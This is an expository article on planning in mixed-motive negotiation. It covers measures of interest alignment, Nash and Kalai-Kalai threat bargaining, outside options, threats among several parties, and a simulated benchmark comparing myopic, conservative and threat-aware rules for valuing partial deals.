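# Planning strategies in mixed-motive negotiation under aligned and opposed interests

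## What mixed-motive negotiation is and how alignment of interests is measured

Mixed-motive negotiation is bargaining in which some agreements would benefit all parties, but the parties disagree about which agreement is best. In wage talks and trade treaty negotiations, for example, each side would rather settle than not but prefers its own terms. Negotiators have to plan because an early concession may bring a benefit only later, or never. The right plan depends partly on how far their interests coincide with the other side's, which is called the alignment of interests. Alignment ranges from fully shared interests to direct opposition, and researchers measure it in several ways that cannot be converted into one another.

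The term "mixed-motive" comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) places the mixed game between two limiting cases. In pure conflict, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In pure coordination, the players want exactly the same thing and can fail only by misreading each other, like two people who must meet in a town without having named a place. In Schelling's illustration, Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each must choose whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins a prize when they choose the same station and Holmes wins it when they choose different ones, the game is pure conflict. If both win by choosing the same station, it is pure coordination. The game is mixed if both gain by getting off together but Holmes does better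 at one station and Moriarty at another. "Mixed" refers to a player's relation to the other player, who is both partner and competitor, and not to uncertainty about his own wishes.

Most real dealings fall in this middle region. *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for that year's economics prize, describes the bargainer's difficulty as balancing the wish for a large share against the fear of reaching no agreement.

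### An example with two parties and two issues

Suppose two towns, Ashby and Brook, are negotiating over a toll bridge between them. They have to decide whether the bridge opens early or late and how to divide 6 points of toll revenue. Each town gets 4 points from an early opening and 1 point from a late one. If the talks fail, the old ferry keeps running, and Ashby, which owns it, gets 2 points while Brook gets nothing.

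| Outcome | Ashby | Brook | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Early opening, all tolls to Ashby | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Early opening, tolls split 4 to 2 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Early opening, all tolls to Brook | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Late opening, tolls split 4 to 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The first row shows the disagreement payoffs, which each party gets if there is no deal. The joint gain is a deal's total payoff minus the total without a deal. It is 12 points for any deal with an early opening and 6 for any deal with a late one. The toll split affects how the towns divide this gain, but not its size. With an early opening, splitting the tolls 4 to 2 leaves each town 6 points better off than with the ferry, while an even split leaves Ashby 5 points better off and Brook 7.

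Schelling proposed identifying games like this one by plotting every outcome as a point, with one party's payoff on each axis. In pure conflict all the points lie on a falling line, and in pure common interest they lie on a rising one. A mixed game has at least one pair of points on a rising line and at least one pair on a falling line. The bridge negotiation is mixed because moving the opening from late to early benefits both towns, while moving a toll point from one town to the other benefits one at the other's expense. Schelling also observed that two pure conflicts, negotiated together, usually leave room for a deal, because each side can give way on the dispute that matters less to it.

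Suppose the councils settle one issue at a time, and every signature is a binding commitment, a promised action that nobody can withdraw later. After they sign for an early opening, Ashby would have 4 points if the talks stopped there. If its council expects to win half the tolls afterwards, it can expect to finish with 7. That expected total is Ashby's continuation value, which is what a party can expect to have at the end of the negotiation, given the commitments made so far. Negotiators have to estimate it because it depends on deals they haven't made yet.

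Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, compared three simple rules for estimating the value of a partial deal. Under the myopic rule, a negotiator values the deal at what it would be worth if talks stopped now. Under the conservative rule, a negotiator assumes that the goals they favor will come about anyway, and so judges the deal only by the harm it adds. Under the threat-aware rule, a negotiator assumes that harms others would willingly cause will happen anyway, and so judges the deal mainly by the gains it secures.

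The three rules can give different results for the same offer. Suppose Brook proposes an early opening together with a new lorry route. Ashby would lose 1 point from the lorries' noise, but Brook wants the route and could build it alone. Under the myopic rule, Ashby moves from 2 points to 3, a gain of 1. Under the conservative rule, the early opening would happen anyway, so the offer adds only the lorries, a loss of 1. Under the threat-aware rule, the lorries would come anyway, so the offer only replaces the ferry with the bridge, a gain of 2. The lorry route is a credible threat under this last rule, meaning a harmful act that would not leave those able to carry it out worse off.

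### Measures of alignment

The most direct measure is the correlation between the parties' payoffs across the possible outcomes. Schelling proposed using it to describe the whole range of games, from pure conflict (perfect negative correlation) to common interest (perfect positive correlation). The bridge negotiation allows fourteen deals (two dates times seven ways of dividing six toll points), and the correlation between Ashby's and Brook's payoffs across them is −0.28. But the figure depends on which deals count as possible. If an outside rule guarantees each town at least two toll points, six deals remain and the correlation becomes +0.54, although neither town values anything differently. Schelling similarly warned that a pure conflict becomes a mixed game when a player gains the power to threaten damage or offer compensation, because this adds outcomes that lie off the downward-sloping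 line formed by the original payoffs.

A coarser version compares only the signs of the parties' payoffs, which show whether they like and dislike the same goals. Benac and colleagues set alignment at roughly this level when they generate games by computer. Their program gives every goal and every player a list of hidden traits, and a player's payoff from a goal is the match between the two lists plus random noise. For a "more cooperative" game, the program draws the players' traits from a distribution with a positive mean, which pushes their tastes in the same direction. For a "more adversarial" game, the mean is zero, so the players' tastes are unrelated rather than opposed. When payoffs centre on zero, two such players should both like or both dislike a goal about half the time, so their interests are far less opposed than those of chess players.

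In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein instead classified encounters by whether each agent is better off because the other is present. In a cooperative encounter, both agents prefer some joint plan to achieving their goals alone. In a compromise encounter, each agent would rather be alone but, given the other's presence, prefers a deal to leaving things as they are. In a conflict encounter, no deal is acceptable to both. An encounter can also be cooperative for one agent and a compromise for the other.

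Their examples use coloured blocks in numbered slots, and each pick-up or put-down counts as one operation. In the cooperative case, two agents want to swap the places of two blocks. Either agent alone would need four operations, but together they need only four in total, so each saves two. In the compromise case, each agent alone would need two operations, but each had planned to use the other's block as a base. Satisfying both takes eight operations, six by one agent and two by the other. If the first agent values its goal at 3 operations and the second at 6, the goals are worth 9 together, one more than the joint plan requires. A lottery over who takes the larger role then gives each agent an expected gain of half an operation. If the second agent valued its goal at only 4, the total would be 7, and the same blocks and goals would produce a conflict. The category therefore depends on how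 much the agents value their goals as well as on whether the goals are compatible.

Parties in "conflict" under this scheme can still share some interests. For example, suppose two agents want the same block in different slots, but both also want another stack reversed. Each values its whole goal at 8 and would need ten operations to reach it alone, so neither would act alone. If they reverse the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, and then toss a coin for the disputed block, each has an expected profit of 1, so this is a mixed-motive game by Schelling's test.

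For experiments with people the usual setting is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Four payoffs define it: T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector, with T > R > P > S. Rapoport (1967) gave the game an index in *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma*:

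K = (R − P) / (T − S)

K is the amount each player gains when both move from defection to cooperation, divided by the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the game. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means less conflict between private and common benefit. If T = 50, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −50, then K = (1 + 1) / (50 + 50) = 0.02. According to *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer*, this game drew the least cooperation of the seven versions of the dilemma that Rapoport and his colleague Al Chammah ran, with players cooperating in 26.8 per cent of choices, compared with 77.4 per cent in the most cooperative version.

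In *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, Fischer and Savranevski (2023) calculate how confident a player must be that the other will make the same choice for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff. Their threshold equals 1 / (1 + K), which helps to interpret K. At K = 0.02, a player would have to be 98 per cent sure.

K reduces four payoffs to one number, which loses information. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out that games with very different incentives can have the same K, and that several studies have found different rates of cooperation at the same K. In their own pooled experiments, K accounted for about a quarter of the variation in average cooperation.

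Another approach puts a weight on the other party's payoff. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) do this in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a survey of systems built from several language models. They write an agent's payoff in a mixed-motive game as α times a private payoff plus (1 − α) times a payoff shared by the whole team. If the shared payoff is the sum of the two sides' points and α is one half, Ashby's council counts its own points in full and Brook's at half value.

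The weight each party gives the other's points has a large effect on what they are negotiating about. If the bridge table stays the same but each council counts the other's points in full, both care only about the total, so the tolls stop mattering and they have a pure common interest in an early opening. If each council instead counts the other's points as losses, both care only about the difference between the towns' points, so the opening date stops mattering and they are in pure conflict over tolls. Hao and colleagues' formula keeps α between 0 and 1, so it covers indifference and goodwill but not spite.

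An experimenter can also assign alignment as a role, which is common in work with language models. The experimenter instructs one negotiator to be cooperative, another to consider only its own score, and a third to act as a saboteur. These roles indicate the direction of alignment but not its degree. For example, telling a party to be a saboteur does not specify how many of its own points it should give up to make the others lose one. A party may also play its role badly.

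### Payoffs, motives and payoff profile

Correlation and K describe payoffs, meaning what each outcome brings a party, while weights and roles describe motives, meaning what the party is trying to achieve. Writers use "cooperative" for both, which invites confusion. In Benac and colleagues' simulations, every player tries to maximise its own final payoff, even in the cooperative games, where the players happen to want similar things. Benac and colleagues mention that players could instead maximise the group's total payoff, or the payoff of whoever gets least, which would change their motives but not the payoffs.

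In experiments with people, the experimenter controls only the payoffs. Gächter and colleagues call the entries in their tables material payoffs and make no claim about how these relate to what people care about more broadly. If people cared only about the money, everyone would defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and K would make no difference. Many cooperate, so the cooperation rate depends on both the payoffs and the subjects' motives. AI agents with the same owner can also have different motives. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list mixed motives among the ways AI agents run by one organisation can fail, because each agent may pursue its own objective to a result that is poor for all.

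Alignment is also distinct from the payoff profile, which is whether the goals at stake are mostly good for the parties (positive-dominated), mostly bad (negative-dominated) or mixed (balanced). Two villages that both dread a landfill, a motorway and a prison agree completely, though nearly all the options they face are bad. Two heirs may agree about very little when dividing an estate, even if everything in it is good. Benac and colleagues vary the two properties separately, setting alignment through the players' hidden traits and the profile through the range of payoffs, which runs from −20 to 20 in balanced games, −8 to 30 in positive-dominated games and −30 to 8 in negative-dominated games.

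Moving the whole payoff range downwards leaves correlations unchanged but makes many small positive payoffs negative. If payoffs were spread evenly between −30 and 8, almost four in five would be negative, and two players with unrelated preferences would agree on the sign of two goals in three, compared with one in two in a balanced game. So an "adversarial" game dominated by negative payoffs contains a good deal of agreement, mostly about what to avoid.

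### Why the measures do not share a scale

These measures cannot all be converted into one number that ranks the studies from conflict to harmony, even within the prisoner's dilemma. A game with T = 10, R = 6, P = 2, S = 0 and one with T = 10, R = 9, P = 5, S = 0 both have K = 0.4. But the players' payoffs across the four outcomes correlate at −0.69 in the first game and −0.61 in the second, so K does not determine the correlation. K is undefined outside the prisoner's dilemma, including in the bridge negotiation, which has no T or S.

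The other measures use different reference points. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a deal with how an agent would fare alone in the world, which a correlation between payoffs does not capture. A weight is a property of a party and can stay fixed while the payoffs change. "Opposed interests" can therefore mean unrelated tastes in a simulation, a strictly zero-sum board game, or an instruction to do damage. A strategy that does well under one of these conditions has not been tested under the others. Comparisons are safest within a single study, where the experimenter varies one measure and holds the rest of the design constant.

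### What "wins" can mean

A planning rule can be judged by how much it gets for the party that uses it, as in most tournaments, or by how much it gets for the group. Benac and colleagues measure the group's gain by adding up, over all players, the final payoff minus what each player would have had if everyone had chosen commitments without negotiating. A high total can still leave some players with a bad result. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore treat the sum as a secondary criterion, since a self-interested agent will not generally accept less to raise the total. Their first criterion is Pareto optimality, which means that no agent could do better without another doing worse.

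The last standard is closeness to optimal play. In games small enough for a computer to solve completely, Benac and colleagues calculate what each player would receive if everyone bargained perfectly in their own interest, then add up how far the actual payoffs are above or below those figures. Suppose perfect play over the bridge ends with 8 points for Ashby and 6 for Brook. A rule that gives Ashby 10 and Brook 4 is better for Ashby, leaves the group's total at 14, and has an error of 4. In the first of the two dilemmas above, perfect self-interested play gives each player 2 points. If both players cooperate, they get 6 each, which is 8 points better for the group but also an error of 8.

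## Bargaining theory: what a threat is worth as interests converge

Whether a negotiator should plan around threats depends partly on how much those threats can change the final deal. Game theorists have shown that when two parties know each other's payoffs, can pay each other money and can make binding promises, threats are worth less as the parties' interests converge, and nothing when they want exactly the same thing. With three or more parties, threats can have value even when everyone's payoffs are identical.

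### Nash's bargaining with variable threats

In his first work on bargaining, the mathematician John Nash took the disagreement payoffs as given, like the income from Ashby's ferry. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations where the parties can make threats. A union, for example, can threaten a full strike or a ban on overtime, and its choice affects what the employer will concede.

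Nash's procedure has two stages. First, each party declares a threat, the action it will take if there is no deal. The two threats together determine the disagreement payoffs. The parties then agree on a joint plan and divide the joint gain, or surplus. If they can pay each other, they choose the plan with the highest total payoff and divide the surplus equally. Both know this in advance, so each chooses its threat with the division in mind.

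*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) uses the example of two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Every day each vendor chooses between the airport, which has 80 customers, and the beach, which has 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and Vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally. In the table, Vendor 1's profit comes first.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
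|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach, because each earns more there whatever the other does. Vendor 1 makes 300 and Vendor 2 makes 100, a total of 400. The best joint plan sends Vendor 1 to the beach and Vendor 2 to the airport, for a total of 680. If both threaten to go to the beach, they split the surplus of 280 equally, so Vendor 1 ends with 440 and Vendor 2 with 240. To reach this split, Vendor 1 makes 600 at the beach and pays 160 to Vendor 2 for staying away.

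A little algebra shows why these are the right threats. Call the disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂, and the highest total s. Vendor 1 ends with

d₁ + (s − d₁ − d₂)/2 = s/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

and Vendor 2 ends with s/2 − (d₁ − d₂)/2. The threats have no effect on s. As Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, explain, this means that only the difference between the disagreement payoffs matters. Vendor 1 wants a large difference and Vendor 2 a small one. By going to the beach, Vendor 1 stays at least 200 ahead, whereas at the airport the lead could shrink to 40. Vendor 2 also does best by threatening the beach, which keeps Vendor 1's lead to 200 instead of 520. A threat can therefore improve a party's share even if carrying it out would hurt both, as long as it would hurt the other party more.

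### Splitting a game into a shared part and an opposed part

Kalai and Kalai reach the same result by a different route. Let A be the table of Vendor 1's payoffs and B the table of Vendor 2's. Then

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2)

The first term gives both vendors the average of their two payoffs in each outcome, so it is a game of pure common interest. The second term gives each vendor the difference between its own payoff and that average. One vendor's gain in this term is always the other's loss, so it is a game of pure conflict. Every two-party game splits into two such parts in exactly one way.

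| Vendor 1, Vendor 2 | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

In the shared part the vendors simply pick the best outcome, which gives them 340 each. In the opposed part each vendor uses worst-case planning, which means choosing the action whose worst outcome is best. Vendor 1 can be sure of 100 at the beach but only 20 at the airport. Vendor 2 can lose at most 100 at the beach but up to 260 at the airport. Both therefore choose the beach, and the result, 100 to Vendor 1 and −100 to Vendor 2, is the minimax value of the opposed part. Adding the two results gives

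(440, 240) = (340, 340) + (100, −100)

Vendor 2 goes to the airport in the shared part and to the beach in the opposed part. These choices are compatible because the vendors carry out only the shared plan, while the opposed part is hypothetical. Kalai and Kalai's longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), treats the opposed part as a contest in which each player tries to show by how much it could outplay the other. The value of that contest determines how much the weaker player pays the stronger.

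Several arguments support accepting this value as the right one. Nash's earlier report, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), derives a solution in two ways, one from general properties that any solution should have and one from a model of the negotiation itself. Other theorists, including Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, designed their own schemes for bargaining or arbitration, and Kalai and Kalai find that all the major schemes agree once the parties can pay each other. They also prove that this value is the only solution that meets five simple conditions. One is that the parties achieve the highest possible total, and another is that having an extra option never leaves a party worse off. Ordinary equilibrium play does not meet this last condition, because the other side may respond to the new option in a way that hurts the party that has it.

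### The same game with more or less conflict

The split also lets us vary how opposed the vendors' interests are without changing who they are or what they can do. We multiply the shared part by 1 − w and the opposed part by w, so their interests are identical at w = 0 and directly opposed at w = 1. Kalai and Kalai do not use this weighting. The table below illustrates it using their figures, and the row for w = 0.5 is their original game with every payoff halved.

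| w | Correlation of payoffs across the four outcomes | Vendor 1's value | Vendor 2's value | Vendor 1's advantage from threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 340 | 340 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 280 | 230 | 25 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 220 | 120 | 50 |
| 0.75 | −0.92 | 160 | 10 | 75 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 100 | −100 | 100 |

If Vendor 1 ignores threats and accepts an equal share of the highest total, it gives up 100w. That is 9 per cent of its value at w = 0.25, 23 per cent at w = 0.5 and 47 per cent at w = 0.75. At w = 1 there is no joint gain to share, so all of Vendor 1's value comes from its advantage in threats.

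The loss from a breakdown grows as interests converge, while the advantage from threats shrinks. If the vendors carry out their threats and both go to the beach, they lose 280(1 − w) between them compared with the best plan. At w = 0.75 they would lose 70 in a dispute over an advantage of 75, but at w = 0.25 they would lose 210 in a dispute over an advantage of 25. A negotiator who shares most of the other side's interests therefore has little to gain by insisting on an advantage from threats, and a lot to lose if the talks collapse.

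The rate of 100 per unit of w is specific to these vendors. In other games, one party can have a large advantage even when the payoffs are closely aligned. Kohlberg and Neyman's 2017 working paper, also called *Cooperative Strategic Games*, gives an example in which Player 1 chooses between two rows and Player 2 between two columns. The top row pays (2, 1) or (−1, −2), depending on the column, and the bottom row pays (−2, −1) or (1, 2). The players seem to be in the same position, since each can guarantee itself 0, the set of possible payoffs is symmetrical, and their payoffs have a correlation of 0.8. One might expect them to split the highest total, 3, equally.

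But the value is 2 for Player 1 and 1 for Player 2. Whichever column Player 2 chooses, Player 1 is one point ahead in the top row and one point behind in the bottom row, so only Player 1 can decide who leads. The correlation between payoffs cannot show this advantage because it contains no information about which player controls which outcomes.

### When the other side has reason to believe a threat

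Nash assumed that parties commit to their threats. If a party cannot, the other side has to judge whether it would carry out its threat. In another example from Kohlberg and Neyman's 2021 paper, Player 1 can leave both players with nothing. If Player 1 does not, Player 2 chooses between payoffs of (1, 5) and (2, 4).

Nash's solution is 3 points each. Player 2 chooses (1, 5) and gives Player 1 two points not to carry out a threat that would hurt them both. If Player 2 refuses, Player 1 gets 1 point by backing down and 0 by carrying out the threat. A Player 2 who expects Player 1 to follow its own interest will therefore ignore the threat and keep all 5 points. Kohlberg and Neyman acknowledge that this is an "incredible threat" in a purely competitive analysis, but they argue that negotiators seeking a cooperative settlement cannot disregard it.

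Their preferred solution does make a threat less valuable when the player making it would lose more by carrying it out. If ruining the deal leaves Player 1 with −1 instead of 0 when Player 2 holds out for (1, 5), Player 1's value falls from 3 to 2.5. An older solution by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley assigns 3.5 points to Player 1 in both versions, because it counts the damage Player 1 can do to Player 2 but not what Player 1 would lose by doing it.

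How much a threat would hurt the other side and whether its maker would carry it out are separate questions. In the example, Player 2 loses five points if the deal is ruined and Player 1 loses only one. This makes the threat powerful in Nash's calculation, but Player 1 would still rather not carry it out. Slantchev (2014) argues in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, that a credible threat doesn't have to hurt its target more than its maker, contrary to a common belief. A threat is credible if its maker would prefer to carry it out when the time comes. Benac and colleagues' threat-aware rule relies on a similar test.

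A party can sometimes make a doubtful threat credible. Slantchev lists three methods: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. A union leader who promises members a strike, and would lose office by backing down, is using the second method. The leader may still dislike the strike but now has a reason to call it.

Converging interests also make threats harder to believe. In the original vendors' game, Vendor 2 would earn 100 at a crowded beach and 80 at the airport, so its threat is what it would do anyway. At w = 0.25, if Vendor 1 is at the beach, Vendor 2 earns 190 at the airport and 125 at the beach, so it would lose 65 by carrying out its threat. Vendor 1 still prefers the beach whatever Vendor 2 does. The two vendors would therefore follow the best joint plan without any agreement, earning 320 and 190.

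The value in the table for w = 0.25, (280, 230), therefore includes 40 that Vendor 1 pays Vendor 2 to withdraw a threat Vendor 2 does not want to carry out. If Vendor 1 does not believe the threat, it can refuse to pay and keep 320, which is 65 more than an equal split.

Splitting the payoffs into shared and opposed parts shows when a threat stops being credible. Suppose that, given what the other party is doing, an action reduces the shared part by a and improves the acting party's position in the opposed part by b. That party gains from the action only if wb > (1 − w)a, or equivalently w > a/(a + b). For Vendor 2's move to the beach, a = 340 − 200 = 140 and b = 260 − 100 = 160, so the threat is credible only when w is above about 0.47.

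### Alternating offers and outside options

Nash's procedure does not include any haggling. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a model in which two parties take turns to propose how to divide a pie, and each refusal costs them time. Suppose the pie is worth 100 and loses a tenth of its value with every round of delay. Let x be the amount that the proposer can keep. The responder could refuse and become the proposer in the next round, when the same share of the smaller pie would be worth 0.9x. The proposer has to offer at least this much and has no reason to offer more, so

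100 − x = 0.9x

and x is about 52.6. The responder accepts 47.4 at once. As delay becomes cheaper, the advantage of going first disappears and the shares approach 50 each. Rubinstein proved that no other division is possible if neither party believes threats that the other would not want to carry out.

The economist Rasmusen derives an equal split from a model in which tough bargaining risks a complete breakdown. The party with the larger share has more to lose if talks fail, so it has less incentive to be tough. Delay and the risk of breakdown both push the parties towards equal shares, even though neither party cares about equality.

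Now suppose that one party has an outside option, a payoff it can get elsewhere by leaving the talks for good. If the option is worth 30, a threat to leave is not credible, because the party expects 50 if it stays, so the split remains 50–50. If the option is worth 60, the party would leave rather than accept 50, so the other party has to raise its offer to 60 and keeps 40. Under what economists call the outside-option principle, an outside option affects the deal only if it is worth more than the share the party would get without it.

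Nash's method gives different figures because it adds half the surplus to whatever a party would get without a deal. The table shows one party's share of a pie of 100 under both methods when the other party has no alternative to a deal.

| Walk-away payoff | Share if the surplus is divided equally | Share under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

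Which column applies depends on when the party receives the payoff from its alternative. Dividing the surplus makes sense if the party receives that payoff during the talks, since the income makes it easier to wait. The outside-option principle applies if the party must end the talks to collect it. In the bridge negotiation, an early opening is worth 14 points in total. If Ashby earns its 2 points from the ferry for as long as the talks last, it can expect 8 points and Brook 6. If Ashby had to give up the bridge permanently to earn them, it could not credibly threaten to leave, and each town could expect 7.

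### How often cooperation depends on a threat

The political scientist Steven Brams has studied threats in the smallest possible games, in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In 21 of the 78 such games, both players rank the same outcome first. Brams and Ismail (2018), in *Stabilizing Cooperative Outcomes in Two-Person Games*, call the other 57 conflict games. They define a cooperative outcome as one that is at least second best for both players, and ask when the players can sustain one.

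Such an outcome exists in 44 of the conflict games. In 25 of these, neither player would gain by moving away from it, so cooperation needs no support. In the other 19, which include the prisoner's dilemma, at least one player would gain in the short term by abandoning a cooperative outcome.

Brams and Ismail find that foresight is enough to prevent this in 16 of the 19 if the players start at the cooperative outcome. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the players take turns changing or keeping their choices. Suppose both are cooperating, which each ranks 3. If one player defects, it moves up to 4 and the other drops to 1. The other player would then defect too, leaving both at 2, and neither would want to move again. A player who foresees this does not defect. Players who start from mutual defection stay there even with foresight.

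In the remaining three of the 57 games, cooperation depends on one player's credible threat to bring about an outcome that is worse for both. This small count includes only games where players need a threat to sustain cooperation, but a player might also use a threat to get a better deal in a game that is already stable. The count also weights each type of game equally, although some may be much more common than others in real disputes.

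Brams defines "threat power" as a player's ability to make the other believe a threat that would hurt them both. He justifies this by assuming that the players will meet again, so carrying out such a threat now makes the next one more convincing. Ericson and Zeager (2007), in *Ultimate Outcomes in Refugee Negotiations*, object that this is ad hoc, because the model contains no later meetings. Adding them would also be hard, because weighing a loss now against a gain later requires knowing the size of each, and the model only ranks outcomes from 1 to 4.

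Ericson and Zeager prefer a version of the theory by the mathematician Stephen Willson, in which play ends only when both players decline to move, one after the other. Players can then make credible threats without any special power. Ericson and Zeager compared this version with Brams's basic version, which does not include threat power, by applying both to eight refugee crises in which governments negotiated over asylum and aid. In 1999, for example, Macedonia closed its border to refugees from Kosovo when it had no assurance of help from NATO. Willson's version explained some outcomes better than Brams's and was never clearly worse.

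The evidence is thin because Ericson and Zeager worked out each government's preferences from historical accounts and did not attempt a statistical test with so few cases. Their comparison does show that the rules of play affect the predicted outcome. For the Cuban boatlift of 1965, Brams's basic version predicts an outcome that one government ranks first and the other second, while Willson's version uses the same rankings but predicts the outcome for which those ranks are reversed.

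### Negotiations without side payments

Theories of two-party bargaining agree only when the parties can make side payments. Without them, the vendors can still use a lottery to decide who gets the beach, but they cannot choose the plan with the highest total and compensate Vendor 2. Nash's original rule selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. Here that means tossing a coin for the beach, which gives the vendors 420 and 140 on average. A rule that gives both vendors the same gain leads to 360 and 160. The totals are 560 and 520, compared with 680 with side payments.

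Kalai and Kalai also assume that a dollar is worth the same to both players and that neither minds risk. If one vendor needs 100 dollars a day to avoid bankruptcy, the difference in profits does not capture the full effect of a threat to that vendor's income.

### Threats among three or more parties

The split into shared and opposed parts works for any number of players, but the minimax value that settles the opposed part exists only for two. Kohlberg and Neyman therefore take each possible group of players and treat it as one party and everyone else as another. The group's threat power is the largest lead in total payoff that it can guarantee over the rest. To find a player's value, they average the threat power of the groups of each size that include the player, then average the results across sizes. With two players, this gives the same answer as Nash's procedure.

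In one of their examples, four players each receive 1 point if Player 1 approves a project and nothing if Player 1 blocks it, so their interests are identical. On its own, Player 1 can do no better than block the project, because approval would put the other three 2 points ahead in total. Its threat power alone is therefore 0. A group that includes Player 1 has a threat power of 0 with two members, 2 with three and 4 with all four. Player 1's value is the average of these four numbers, 1.5 points, and each of the others gets about 0.83.

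With two players, the same power to block gains Player 1 nothing, and both players get 1 point. The power is worth more in larger groups because Player 1 always loses one point by blocking, while the others' combined loss grows with their number. In a very large group, Player 1 gets about a quarter of the total. The two-party result that threats lose all their value when interests coincide therefore does not hold in larger negotiations, at least when players can commit to their threats. If they cannot, the others can point out that Player 1 would lose a point by blocking the project, and refuse to give Player 1 anything extra.

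The value of a power to block also depends on whether others can get around it. Kohlberg and Neyman consider regulators who have no stake in the projects they approve. When there are many projects and a single decision covers them all, one regulator's position is worth 25 per cent of total output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth about 42 per cent. If approval from either is enough, they are together worth about 8.5 per cent. Punishment reduces these values. In the 2017 paper, a regulator's position loses three quarters of its value if the regulator expects a penalty equal to half the output it blocks.

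### Private information and agreements that nobody can enforce

Kalai and Kalai extend their method to some cases in which the parties know different things. In the longer paper's version of the vendors' game, Vendor 1 earns $1 per hot dog and Vendor 2 earns $2. Demand is 40 at the airport and averages 100 at the beach. Vendor 1's value is 95 and Vendor 2's is 145. Now suppose demand at the beach is 200 on sunny days and zero on cloudy ones, both equally likely, and only Vendor 1 knows the forecast. The best total rises from 240 to 260, because the vendors can use the forecast to decide where to go. Vendor 1's value rises to 115 and Vendor 2's stays at 145, so Vendor 1 receives the whole benefit of its information.

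Information is worth less when someone else has it too. In Kohlberg and Neyman's example, two firms need to know which of two technologies the market will favour. A research firm gets 1 point out of a total of 4 if it alone has the answer, but if a second research firm also has it, each gets only a third of a point.

This works for the vendors because everyone can see afterwards whether the sun shone, which exposes a false forecast. Kalai and Kalai exclude information that stays private forever, such as how much someone enjoys owning a work of art. This restriction is serious because many negotiators' most important secret is how much they want the deal. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite had earlier shown that when each side knows only its own valuation, there may be no procedure that always achieves the best total.

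The deal also has to be enforced. Once Vendor 1 has made 600 at the beach, it has no immediate reason to hand over the promised 160. If Vendor 2 expects this, it will go to the beach as well, and they will be back at 300 and 100. A contract solves this problem, but allowing contracts and commitments creates another, because there are then usually a very large number of stable outcomes. Kalai and Kalai offer their value as a reasonable one for an arbitrator to recommend, and do not claim that it describes how people bargain. They note that players in experiments tend to play fair, sometimes at a cost to themselves, so a negotiator who demands the full amount the formula assigns to a threat may be refused, which the formula does not predict.

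## A simulated negotiation and three rules for valuing a partial deal

Nash's theory deals with a single agreement that settles everything, but parties in larger negotiations usually agree on one piece at a time. At the 2025 United Nations climate conference in Belém, for example, delegates met repeatedly in pairs and small groups and gradually added commitments towards several objectives. Each party then has to judge a partial deal without knowing what later deals will contain. Benac and colleagues turned this problem into a game that a computer can play thousands of times and used it to compare the myopic, conservative and threat-aware rules for valuing a partial deal.

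### How the game works

Each player can commit to a few actions, such as closing a power station or paying into a fund. The negotiation also has a list of goals, each of which requires particular actions from particular players. Every player has its own payoff for each goal, which can be positive or negative. Actions affect payoffs only through the goals they advance.

A linear goal awards points in proportion to how many of its actions the players have committed to, while an all-or-nothing goal awards points only when they have committed to all of them. Suppose a goal needs four actions and is worth 20 points to a player. Three commitments earn that player 15 points if the goal is linear and none if it is all-or-nothing. Players receive their points only at the end of the negotiation.

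The players take turns proposing. The proposer picks one partner and offers a set of new commitments by either or both of them, limited to two each per turn in the main experiments. The partner accepts if the offer does not lower its estimate of its own final payoff, and the commitments then become binding. If the proposer can find no offer that the partner would accept, nothing changes and the turn passes to the next player.

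The players know each other's payoffs, so the proposer can work out which offers the partner would accept. It chooses the acceptable offer it values most, which may leave the partner no better off. The game has no money, so the players cannot divide a surplus as the hot-dog vendors did, and a proposer that wants a concession has to offer an action the partner values.

The program chooses partners using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations and focuses on the promising ones. In the published pseudocode, it scores each continuation by the payoffs the players would have at the point the search reaches, regardless of which rule they use. A conservative or threat-aware player therefore uses its own rule to decide what to offer, but chooses whom to approach partly by a myopic standard. All the players in a run use the same rule, so the tests are a form of self-play.

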